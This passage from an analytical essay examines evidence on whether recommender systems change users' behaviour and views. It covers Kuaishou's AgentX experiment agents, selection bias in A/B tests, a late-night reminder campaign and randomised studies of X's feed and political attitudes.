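To be kept, a change must improve its main measure by a minimum amount, reach statistical significance and do no unacceptable damage to other measures. AgentX combines several business goals into one score, so a fall in one measure does not necessarily stop a change. Severe damage stops it, while moderate damage sends it to a person, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough. The team argues that a strict limit on every measure would reject many good changes because of random fluctuations. These guardrails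 protect business results and aspects of user experience such as retention. A lasting shift in viewers' tastes would not trigger them unless it moved one of those measures.

One pair of experiments shows how the agents respond to viewers. The brainstorming agent suggested promoting videos that people tend to share, save or replay after watching. The first formula multiplied each video's existing score $B$ by a bonus for this behaviour, $P$:

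$$B\,(1 + \beta P)$$

Total watch time rose by just 0.021%, and the variety of what people watched dipped slightly. The evaluation agent suggested that the formula was also rewarding bait, which people share without valuing it. In the second round, the agents gave a bonus only to videos whose $P$ exceeded a threshold $\tau$, let the weight $\beta$ depend on how active the user was, and replaced $B$ with a score $B'$ aimed at watch time:

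$$B'\,(1 + \beta_u \max(P - \tau, 0))$$

Watch time then rose by 0.071%, and the team reports that user experience stayed stable.

Over three weeks, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 did well enough for a full rollout. Of the ideas rejected at review, 65% were turned down because another experiment was already using the setting they needed, and only 1.2% because the hypothesis looked weak or likely to trip a guardrail. Eight of the ten successes were in the main feed, where the gains in time spent in the app add up to 0.561%. The other two, in recommendations for local services, bring in more than 100 million yuan a year.

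One copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, but the engineers' ideas succeeded almost twice as often. By the team's figures, an engineer's successful change also increased time spent in the app by about 0.21% on average, compared with 0.07% for a successful AgentX change to the main feed. AgentX did better overall because it tested many more changes, but their small effects are harder to distinguish from chance.

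### When selection rewards luck

If 100 changes had no effect, testing each at the conventional 5% significance level would still show two or three as improvements. AgentX's ten successes are well above that, but their measured gains are probably larger than the real ones, because a change is more likely to pass when chance has helped it. Repeating the ten tests on new users would show how much larger.

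*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a worse version of the problem at NetEase, another Chinese company. Agents there also propose and write changes to a recommender, in this case for a gaming-community app, but they judge the changes on recorded data, and people decide which ones to test live. If a change beats the current model by enough, the agents keep it and use the changed model as the baseline for later experiments, so a lucky result can become permanent. The paper calls this the "KEEP ratchet", after the label for an accepted change, and warns that it can produce a steady rise in scores that looks like progress.

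For example, suppose the agents test 1,000 changes that have no effect and keep any that seems to add at least 0.001 to the score. Suppose also that the random error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.0005. If the agents remeasure the baseline each time, about 23 changes will pass by chance, each seeming to add about 0.0012. Although none of these gains are real, the gains recorded in the log will total about 0.027.

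In NetEase's records of 1,586 completed evaluations, the agents kept about 4% of changes in one feed and 5% in the other. They could accept a change after a single run because the setting that adjusts the threshold for random variation was switched off. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how many of the accepted changes were false, so they have shown how chance could pass for improvement but not how much of the recorded progress it explains. Nine packages of changes their engineers picked later showed gains on live users, though.

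AgentX is less exposed to earlier false successes because each live test has its own control group, so a false success affects the test and control groups equally. It could still mislead the agents if they record it as a lesson. A long run of successful tests is weak evidence that the agents have learned to influence users, since some of those successes may not have influenced anyone.

### A/B selection as an outer loop

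Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. AgentX's design resembles such a loop, so it could have the same effect, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Suppose a new ranking formula makes people slightly more likely to open the app at breakfast. OneRec-V2's training would not reward the formula for this, because each reward covers one viewing. A test that measures total time in the app over several days would count the extra use, as long as each user stays on the same version. AgentX can ensure this by assigning people by user ID. AgentX would then keep the formula, even if the brainstorming agent had proposed it for an unrelated reason and no engineer had noticed the new habit.

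The same argument does not apply to AutoLR's search, because the people in recorded data have already reacted and no candidate can change what they did. A loop can reveal an incentive to influence users only if it repeatedly selects on the behaviour of people who have used each version. The argument also does not apply to most of *RecHarness*, a general system for improving recommenders that Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) developed at Kuaishou and several universities. Its agents also select on recorded data, and only the chosen candidate went into a seven-day live test on a short-video advertising platform, where it raised revenue by 0.534%.

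AgentX's selection is weaker than in the simulations. It picked ten changes in three weeks, each with a tiny effect, while the outer loop on the simulated news site copied its best learners every ten steps. The tests had to fit within those three weeks, so slower shifts in taste would hardly affect the results. Companies have long selected recommenders by A/B test, and AgentX mainly increases the number of tests. People can read the formulas it proposes more easily than the parameters of a neural network.

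Unlike population-based training, which makes random adjustments, language-model agents can study why a version won and build on the reason. In the sharing experiment, this helped them recognise bait and filter it out. When success is measured by time spent in the app, the same ability could help them find out what makes people form a habit.

Kuaishou could investigate this by returning both groups to the same recommender after a test and checking whether they still behave differently. If the difference lasted longer after the changes that AgentX kept than after those it discarded, selection would be favouring changes with a lasting influence on users. Some of the difference would come from the recommender, because it would still use each group's separate history. The engineers would also have to prevent each version from training on the other's data during the test, since this sharing is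 a common source of error when the systems being compared keep adapting.

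## A temporary campaign that retrained a platform's recommender

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use of its app. It asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers it was time to sleep, and promoted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. The users chosen for the campaign spent more time on the app instead, and two months later they were still using it more at night. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, attribute this to the recommender, which kept learning from how people had reacted.

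### The bedtime experiment

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and left the rest with the ordinary feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day.

During the night hours, the system added a constant to the ranking scores of the reminder clips for each user until one had appeared in that user's feed. Each person therefore received at most one boosted clip in eight days, out of roughly 3,200 videos. About 18.5% of the campaign group got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, whose ordinary feeds occasionally included one.

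During the campaign, total app use was 2.2% higher in the campaign group, or about two minutes a day for a typical user. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.8% higher. A separate analysis by week, which gives slightly lower figures, shows how the differences faded:

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
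| Total app use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Time on short videos | +2.5% | +1.2% | +1.2% | +0.6% |
| Time on live streams | +0.5% | −0.2% | +0.8% | +0.3% |

In every week, the rise in night use is far larger than chance would produce. The evidence for total use is weaker after the campaign, when the differences are about two standard errors up to week 6 and less after that. None of the live-stream differences is statistically significant.

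These averages cover the whole campaign group, including the majority who never got a reminder. If the effect came entirely from people who got one because of the boost, their night use must have risen by 93% of the control group's average. These people were all on the app at night, so their usual night use was probably well above that average, which would make the proportional rise smaller. That rise would still be a remarkable response to one clip of under thirty seconds, and the result needs replicating.

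### From one clip to a different feed

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content and seldom showed it to them, so it collected little evidence that it was wrong. The boost showed them a celebrity clip. The recommender then trained on their reactions and revised its estimates, so their feed suited them better after the boost ended.

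Their mathematical model explains why ordinary use would not have corrected the error. Let $\theta$ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a group of viewers best, and $m$ the recommender's estimate of it, which is also the share it shows. Viewing rises with the quality of the match, $1 - (\theta - m)^2$. New data move the estimate part of the way to the truth:

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\theta$$

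The weight $\omega$ is larger when the data are more informative. Changing the policy is costly, so the platform does so only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, $m$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. With few celebrity clips in the feed, $\omega$ might be 0.2. The estimate rises by only 0.06, to 0.26, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.6, the estimate rises by 0.18, to 0.38, and the platform changes the feed. Match quality rises from 0.91 to 0.99 and stays there after the boost ends.

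This account doesn't require the recommender to plan ahead. A myopic system that updates its estimates would respond the same way, and the platform's staff chose what to promote. But the recommender must be able to learn, because a fixed ranking rule would have gone back to the old feed when the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues could observe which clips people received and how long they watched, but not the recommender's estimates, so they inferred the update from changes in the feed across 38 categories. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain share, while others, such as books and cars, lost share. Most categories still grew in absolute numbers because people were watching more.

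The pattern fits the theory only loosely. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from their usual level of about 3.92% of recommendations to 4.07%, a relative increase of 3.9%. Celebrity entertainment, which the campaign had promoted, rose only from about 2.03% to 2.04%.

The campaign group may simply have stayed up later, which could also explain the new mix. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so it may show more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon. In that case, staying up later would put more night-time content in the group's feeds even if the recommender had learned nothing about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this, but the published comparison uses whole days.

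### Persuasion, novelty and habit

The extra viewing lasted for weeks and spread across categories, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence against two explanations. They argue that the effect should have faded along with the message if the celebrities had persuaded people to enjoy late-night entertainment, and that if the clips were merely a novelty, the extra viewing should have been concentrated on them. The evidence is good against novelty, because a user got at most one boosted clip, but weaker against persuasion, because the effect on night use halved within a week.

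They take more seriously the possibility that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test it, they separate how many videos the recommender shows in each category from the fraction of those that people play. Advertising should raise the fraction played most in categories close to celebrity content. That fraction rose slightly in almost every category, with no clear relation to closeness (p = 0.23), whereas the change in each category's share of recommendations was related to closeness (p < 0.001). This is evidence against advertising for particular categories, but not against a general increase in people's willingness to watch, which would also raise the fraction played in every category.

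Luo and colleagues answer that such an increase should have shown up in live streams, which a different system recommends. But the live-stream figures for the campaign week are imprecise. They are compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 3% rise, which includes the 2% rise in total app use.

Another test compares five groups of people, divided by how much celebrity content the recommender had previously shown them. The recommender should have had most to learn about people with moderate previous exposure. The celebrity share of recommendations did rise most in the second and third groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, compared with 0.6% or less in the others. However, none of the differences from the group with the most previous exposure is statistically significant, so this test adds little evidence.

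Habit is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that paid American adults $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. During the three weeks of payments, participants used social media 56 minutes less a day than a control group. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used it 12 minutes less a day. A temporary incentive can evidently have lasting effects, and a few late nights might likewise increase later use. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but this reply fails if the feed changed only because people were watching at later hours.

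The evidence for habit is also ambiguous, because the apps in that experiment included YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, whose recommenders may have adjusted when people used them less. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, that comes closer to separating the two explanations. Researchers paid some participants to switch off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who had switched off personalisation used Douyin significantly less afterwards, while those who had stopped using it showed no significant change. If habit were the main cause, four weeks of abstinence should have had the larger effect. However, the participants who had switched off personalisation also thought less of Douyin afterwards, so they may have used it less for that reason and not because the algorithm's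 data had changed.

The platform could have identified the cause by removing the campaign week from the recommender's records for half of the campaign group. If their night use had then dropped to the control group's level, the cause would have been the recommender's records of that week, and if it had stayed high, the cause would have been the users themselves.

### Discovering tastes or changing them

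The forced-exploration model assumes that viewers' taste, $\theta$, is fixed, so they liked celebrity content all along and the recommender only learned that they did. The viewing data would look much the same if the clips had created the taste. Ashton and Franklin point out more generally that when a system keeps learning, it is hard to know whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective.

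People may also discover their tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who must try things to learn what they value. They learn most by trying one kind of good at a time, whereas bundles can preserve or even amplify their mistakes. A provider may prefer to hinder this learning, depending on its incentives. A feed can therefore steer someone for years without changing their underlying tastes.

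*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) studied the effects of recommendations by asking people what they expected to like, both before and after a recommendation. The six-month study included over 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. For each user, the researchers randomly divided films that the site rated as good matches into three groups. The site recommended the first group. The researchers asked users about the second without recommending it, which brought the films to mind, and left the third alone. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Being asked about a film raised that rate by 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation raised it by 1.8.

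When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They could have been discovering a film they would like, or they could have been trusting the site's prediction whether or not it was right. Ratings given after watching would be a better way to tell which.

The most useful measurement on the short-video platform would have been how often each group finished randomly chosen celebrity clips after the campaign. The published play rates can't separate changes in the users from changes in the recommender, because the recommender picked different clips for each group. If both groups finished the random clips equally often, only the recommender had learned. If the campaign group finished more, either their tastes had changed or they had discovered a taste they already had. Asking them to re-rate clips they knew well before the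 campaign could help distinguish these explanations, because a change of taste would give them reason to revise their opinions of familiar clips, while discovering that they enjoy something new would give them little reason to.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a related test that companies can already use, in which one group never gets a new feature, one gets it from the start and one gets it later. Once the late group has the feature, any remaining difference between it and the early group comes from the early group's longer exposure. For a redesigned button, that difference measures what users have learned, but for a personalised feed it also includes what the recommender has learned about them, which the company would have to reset separately.

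### When the control group learns too

A control group is meant to show what would have happened without the change. It can't do so if the data from both groups train a shared model. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as the difference between the effect measured when a fraction $\rho$ of users has the new version, $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$, and the effect of moving everyone to it, $\tau^{*}$:

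$$\mathrm{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^{*}$$

Suppose a platform has two kinds of clip. People watch a familiar clip for 5 minutes and a new one for 8, but the model's estimate for the new one is only 4. The old rule always shows the clip with the higher estimate, so it never shows the new clip and the platform gets no data to correct the error. The new rule shows the clip with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picks one of the two at random the other 10%. The random picks soon provide the data to correct the estimate. From then on, the rule shows the new clip 95% of the time, for an average watch time of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.85 minutes.

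| Minutes per clip, after learning | Old rule | New rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule used alone for everyone | 5.00 | 7.85 | +2.85 |
| A/B test with a shared model | 8.00 | 7.85 | −0.15 |

In the A/B test, the new rule's users reveal that the new clip is better, and the old rule then shows it every time without doing any exploration itself. Adopting the new rule would add 2.85 minutes per clip, but the test has a bias of −3 minutes, which makes the new rule look slightly worse. A company that keeps whichever version wins, or an AI agent that treats the result as its reward, would discard the better rule.

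Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that such reversals occur for standard bandit algorithms when the worse one explores too little, but not when it explores too much. They also propose checking the result by gradually giving more users the version that seems better. If overall performance falls, the test probably picked the wrong one. In the example, performance would fall if new clips kept arriving and fewer users were left to try them.

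Live systems show signs of the same problem. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied a test on a large recommender that promoted recently published content in some countries. Viewers in control countries also watched more of it, especially where viewing overlapped most with that of the treated countries. The evidence is correlational, but leakage through shared training data would produce this pattern. Zheng and Zhao report that a new thumbnail format on the games platform Roblox made no significant difference in A/B tests but raised key metrics after launch. They suggest that creators had adapted their thumbnails to the new format. They give no effect sizes, and a comparison made after launch may also reflect unrelated changes.

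Training each version only on its own users' data stops the leak but leaves both with less data, which can also distort the comparison. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided both the users and the videos on one of the largest short-video platforms, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. Reserving some slots for new and little-watched videos more than doubled the number that received over 100 positive reactions within a week. An ordinary A/B test would not have shown this, because both groups can watch a video once either group has discovered it.

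The estimates from the bedtime campaign could have the same bias, because the campaign's data also trained the parts of the recommender that served the control group. This was an auto-induced distributional shift that reached people outside the campaign. Luo and colleagues expect the effect on the control group to be small, since only a tenth of users were in the campaign, and they treat their estimates as lower bounds. The estimates are lower bounds if the shared learning also made control users watch more, which is plausible but unmeasured. They could look for this effect by checking whether night use rose more among control users with tastes similar to the campaign group's.

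## The randomised test of X's feed and political attitudes

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether X's feed changes users' political attitudes. Viewing records couldn't settle whether the bedtime campaign had changed people's tastes, and studies that used bots to follow YouTube's recommendations couldn't measure changes in opinion. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, offered two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. "For you" used a ranking algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from accounts the person didn't follow. Because anyone could switch between the two, the researchers could assign people to a feed without X's cooperation.

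### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

The polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel and screened out 3,434 who did not use X at least several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 completed a first survey in July 2023, and 4,965 completed a second one about seven weeks later. Between the surveys, the researchers paid participants a small sum to stay on one of two feeds, assigned at random. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among the smaller group who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed. People dropped out at nearly the same rate from both feeds.

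Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one for each starting feed. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay.

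| Difference from those who stayed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on (95% interval) | Algorithm switched off (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 (0.23) |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (0.40) |
| Found the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (0.45) |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (0.61) |
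| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 (0.86) |

The second row shows a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a person's priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The score averaged 0.378 among people who stayed on the chronological feed and 0.425 among those who switched. The intervals are wide, so the real shift could be anywhere from less than 0.01 to almost 0.09.

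With so many questions, a few would show differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

People changed some of their positions, but not their party identification or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. The estimated effect on the two combined was −0.004 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in positions, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample is too small to test this difference reliably.

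The browser extension also captured the first 100 posts that each participant would see under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. These participants were mostly Democrats and independents, and their algorithmic feeds still contained far more liberal than conservative posts.

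### Why switching off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues estimated both effects with one equation, which in simplified form is

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1\,C_i T_i + \beta_2\,A_i(1 - T_i) + \beta_3\,A_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is person $i$'s answer, $C_i$ is 1 if they started on the chronological feed, $A_i$ is 1 if they started on the algorithmic feed, and $T_i$ is 1 if they were randomly assigned the algorithmic feed. The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ respectively. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the difference in answers between people who stayed on the algorithmic feed and people who stayed on the chronological one.

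If the algorithm influenced people only while they used it, and both groups responded alike, $\beta_2$ would be about $-\beta_1$. For the combined index, $\beta_1$ is 0.124 and $\beta_2$ is 0.017. A small sample can't explain the missing reversal, because the switching-off experiment had three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment. The p-value for $\beta_2$ is 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal.

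In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the asymmetry the team's most striking finding and said they had not expected the effects to run so clearly in one direction.

The researchers' explanation is that people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm and keep following them after it is switched off. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames, those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

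The researchers also examined the chronological feed that each person would have seen at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. In that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. Going back to "Following" would not have removed those posts, because the recommender had influenced which accounts the users themselves chose to follow.

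This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully test it. No participant had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups of people. Those who had picked the chronological feed were somewhat older and more educated, and used X more often. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible trait, such as a desire for control, could have affected both the choice of feed and the response to it.

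The people whose views shifted were also still using the algorithm when they answered the second survey, so the posts it showed them could have changed their views even if the accounts they had newly followed had no effect. Switching half of these people back to the chronological feed for another seven weeks would show whether the shift lasts. Asking some of that half to unfollow the accounts they had added would show whether the new accounts sustain it.

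### The Meta experiments of 2020

The best-known earlier evidence pointed the other way. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a reverse-chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while the amount of uncivil content they saw fell on Facebook.

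Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers measured polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start. Two other experiments in the same collaboration reduced the amount of content from politically like-minded sources and the amount of reshared content. Neither changed attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess.

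All three Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who were already using the algorithm. On X, the same kind of change had no effect either. The Meta results therefore show that a few months without the algorithm doesn't change people's views, but not what happened when those people first started using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Facebook users, too, kept seeing the accounts that had already persuaded them.

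Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, quitting during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

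Still, nobody has run the switching-on experiment on Facebook. Its feed may never have had a political effect, in which case the two null results agree only by coincidence. Both designs also change the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else keeps posting for an audience the algorithm selects. As Milli and colleagues point out, ranking can influence attitudes by rewarding certain kinds of post, which leads people to write more of them. Those posts also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the feeds cannot detect their effect.

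### Posts people react to and posts they want

The algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues switched on differs from a chronological feed in many ways. Milli and colleagues looked more closely at its objective. In April 2023 the algorithm ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a post, replying to it or spending at least two minutes on it.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts each person's algorithmic feed would have shown, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated these posts in random order. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after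 reading them (by 0.17).

For each post, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower. In internal tests at Twitter, the same kind of ranking had made people spend more time on the site. At least for politics, ranking by predicted reactions selects posts that people respond to but say they want less.

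Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by a different objective. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. However, nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

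Changing the objective altered what readers saw, but their feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's. The comparison may understate the effect a platform could have by ranking all its posts this way, because this feed had only twenty posts to choose from, half of them already picked by the algorithm. The ratings also record reactions to single posts, and those reactions may not last.

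### Moving hostile posts up and down

During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested on X whether hostile posts change how people feel about their political opponents over a week. They reported the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the design and figures in detail.

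The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that altered their "For you" feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, opposition to cooperation between the parties and support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. It left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

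| Difference from control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the week | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

All three measures run from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% intervals. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The effects on anger had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the results don't show how long the change in warmth lasts.

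This experiment changed affective polarisation in a week, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm had no measurable effect on it. This is probably because the extension removed or inserted exactly the posts most likely to affect polarisation, whereas switching feeds changes a mixture of entertainment, news and politics. A feed can therefore be capable of changing polarisation even if its actual ranking does so too weakly to measure.

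Showing users more or fewer hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on engagement. People who saw more reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and people who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Likes moved in the same directions. Time spent and the number of visits did not differ significantly either. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts in general got more than non-political ones. If a platform gains engagement by making users more hostile, the gain was too small for this experiment to detect.

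### Influence, engagement and learning

These experiments are relevant to three claims that are easy to confuse: that the feed changed attitudes, that optimising for engagement caused the change, and that the system learned to change attitudes because it was rewarded for doing so.

The evidence that the feed changed attitudes is good, within limits. Random assignment rules out the explanation that conservatives simply preferred the algorithm, and the effect on the combined index is clearly different from zero. But the evidence comes from one study of active American users in one summer, and only people who had been avoiding the algorithm changed their views.

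It is less clear that engagement optimisation caused the shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm favours popular posts. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the shift a by-product of the ranking amplifying the most engaging political posts on X, which happened to be conservative. If so, a feedback loop moved users in a political direction that nobody chose.

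Elon Musk's preferences could instead explain why X's algorithm favours right-wing content. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions of the code showed a preference for Musk's posts and included measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones, which could have influenced people's feeds. But Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

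Milli and colleagues link engagement ranking to hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues link hostile posts to colder feelings. Neither result explains a move towards conservative positions on crime or Ukraine. To find out whether engagement ranking caused that move, X would have to rank the same pool of posts for engagement for some users and for stated preferences for others, and ask both groups Gauthier and colleagues' questions.

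None of the experiments supports the claim that the system learned to change attitudes because doing so was rewarded. Training a model to predict how someone will react to the next post does not reward it for what that person believes a month later. The feeds also show little sign of targeting. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose views hardly changed, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, whose views did change. A system that had learned whom it could persuade would probably have made the larger increase for Republicans and independents. This is weak evidence, since such a system might show Democrats more conservative posts for another reason, such as to provoke angry replies.

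As at Kuaishou, learning could still enter through an outer loop, in which the company tests versions of the ranking algorithm and keeps the winner. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that bring users back. A version that led people to follow more activists could therefore win a long test if those accounts gave them more reason to return. X could check for this by giving some users in such a test a frozen list of followed accounts. If the winning version lost its advantage among those users, X would be selecting it for the lasting change it makes in whom people follow.

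### X's ranking since 2023

X has since replaced much of the system that these experiments tested. In January 2026 it published code in which a single neural network, derived from the Grok language model, uses a person's past likes, replies and shares to predict how they will react to each post. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company had removed every hand-built feature and most of the hand-written rules. Wiedemann thinks the new version is less transparent than it appears, because the network could have learned a political bias that nobody can find by reading the code.

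The company also keeps adjusting the objective. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X began to favour posts from *mutuals*, people who follow each other. This could weaken the effect Gauthier and colleagues found, since activists with large audiences probably don't follow most of their readers back. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post (*Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

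Peter Mick, an X user who studies each release of the code, lists some of the current weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026. The ranking multiplies the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight, which is 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a click on "not interested". A 20% chance of a like adds 0.14 to a post's score, and a 1% chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.56. The penalty was 43.2 in August and has increased four times since. Three of the increases were almost exactly 10%, 10% and 5%, which looks like step-by-step tuning, though Mick doesn't say how X chooses the numbers.

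X's heavier penalty for "not interested" clicks has moved its feed part of the way towards the ranking that Milli and colleagues simulated, because such a click is closer to a stated preference than a like or a reply is. If their result carries over, the penalty will remove posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side more than it removes attacks on the other side.

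## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

X's feed changed some people's opinions without any sign that it had learned to do so. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated trading in the United States had a much more violent effect, which nobody seems to have wanted. Share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. If programs following fixed rules were enough to cause this, a violent price move alone is not evidence that a system has learned to move prices.

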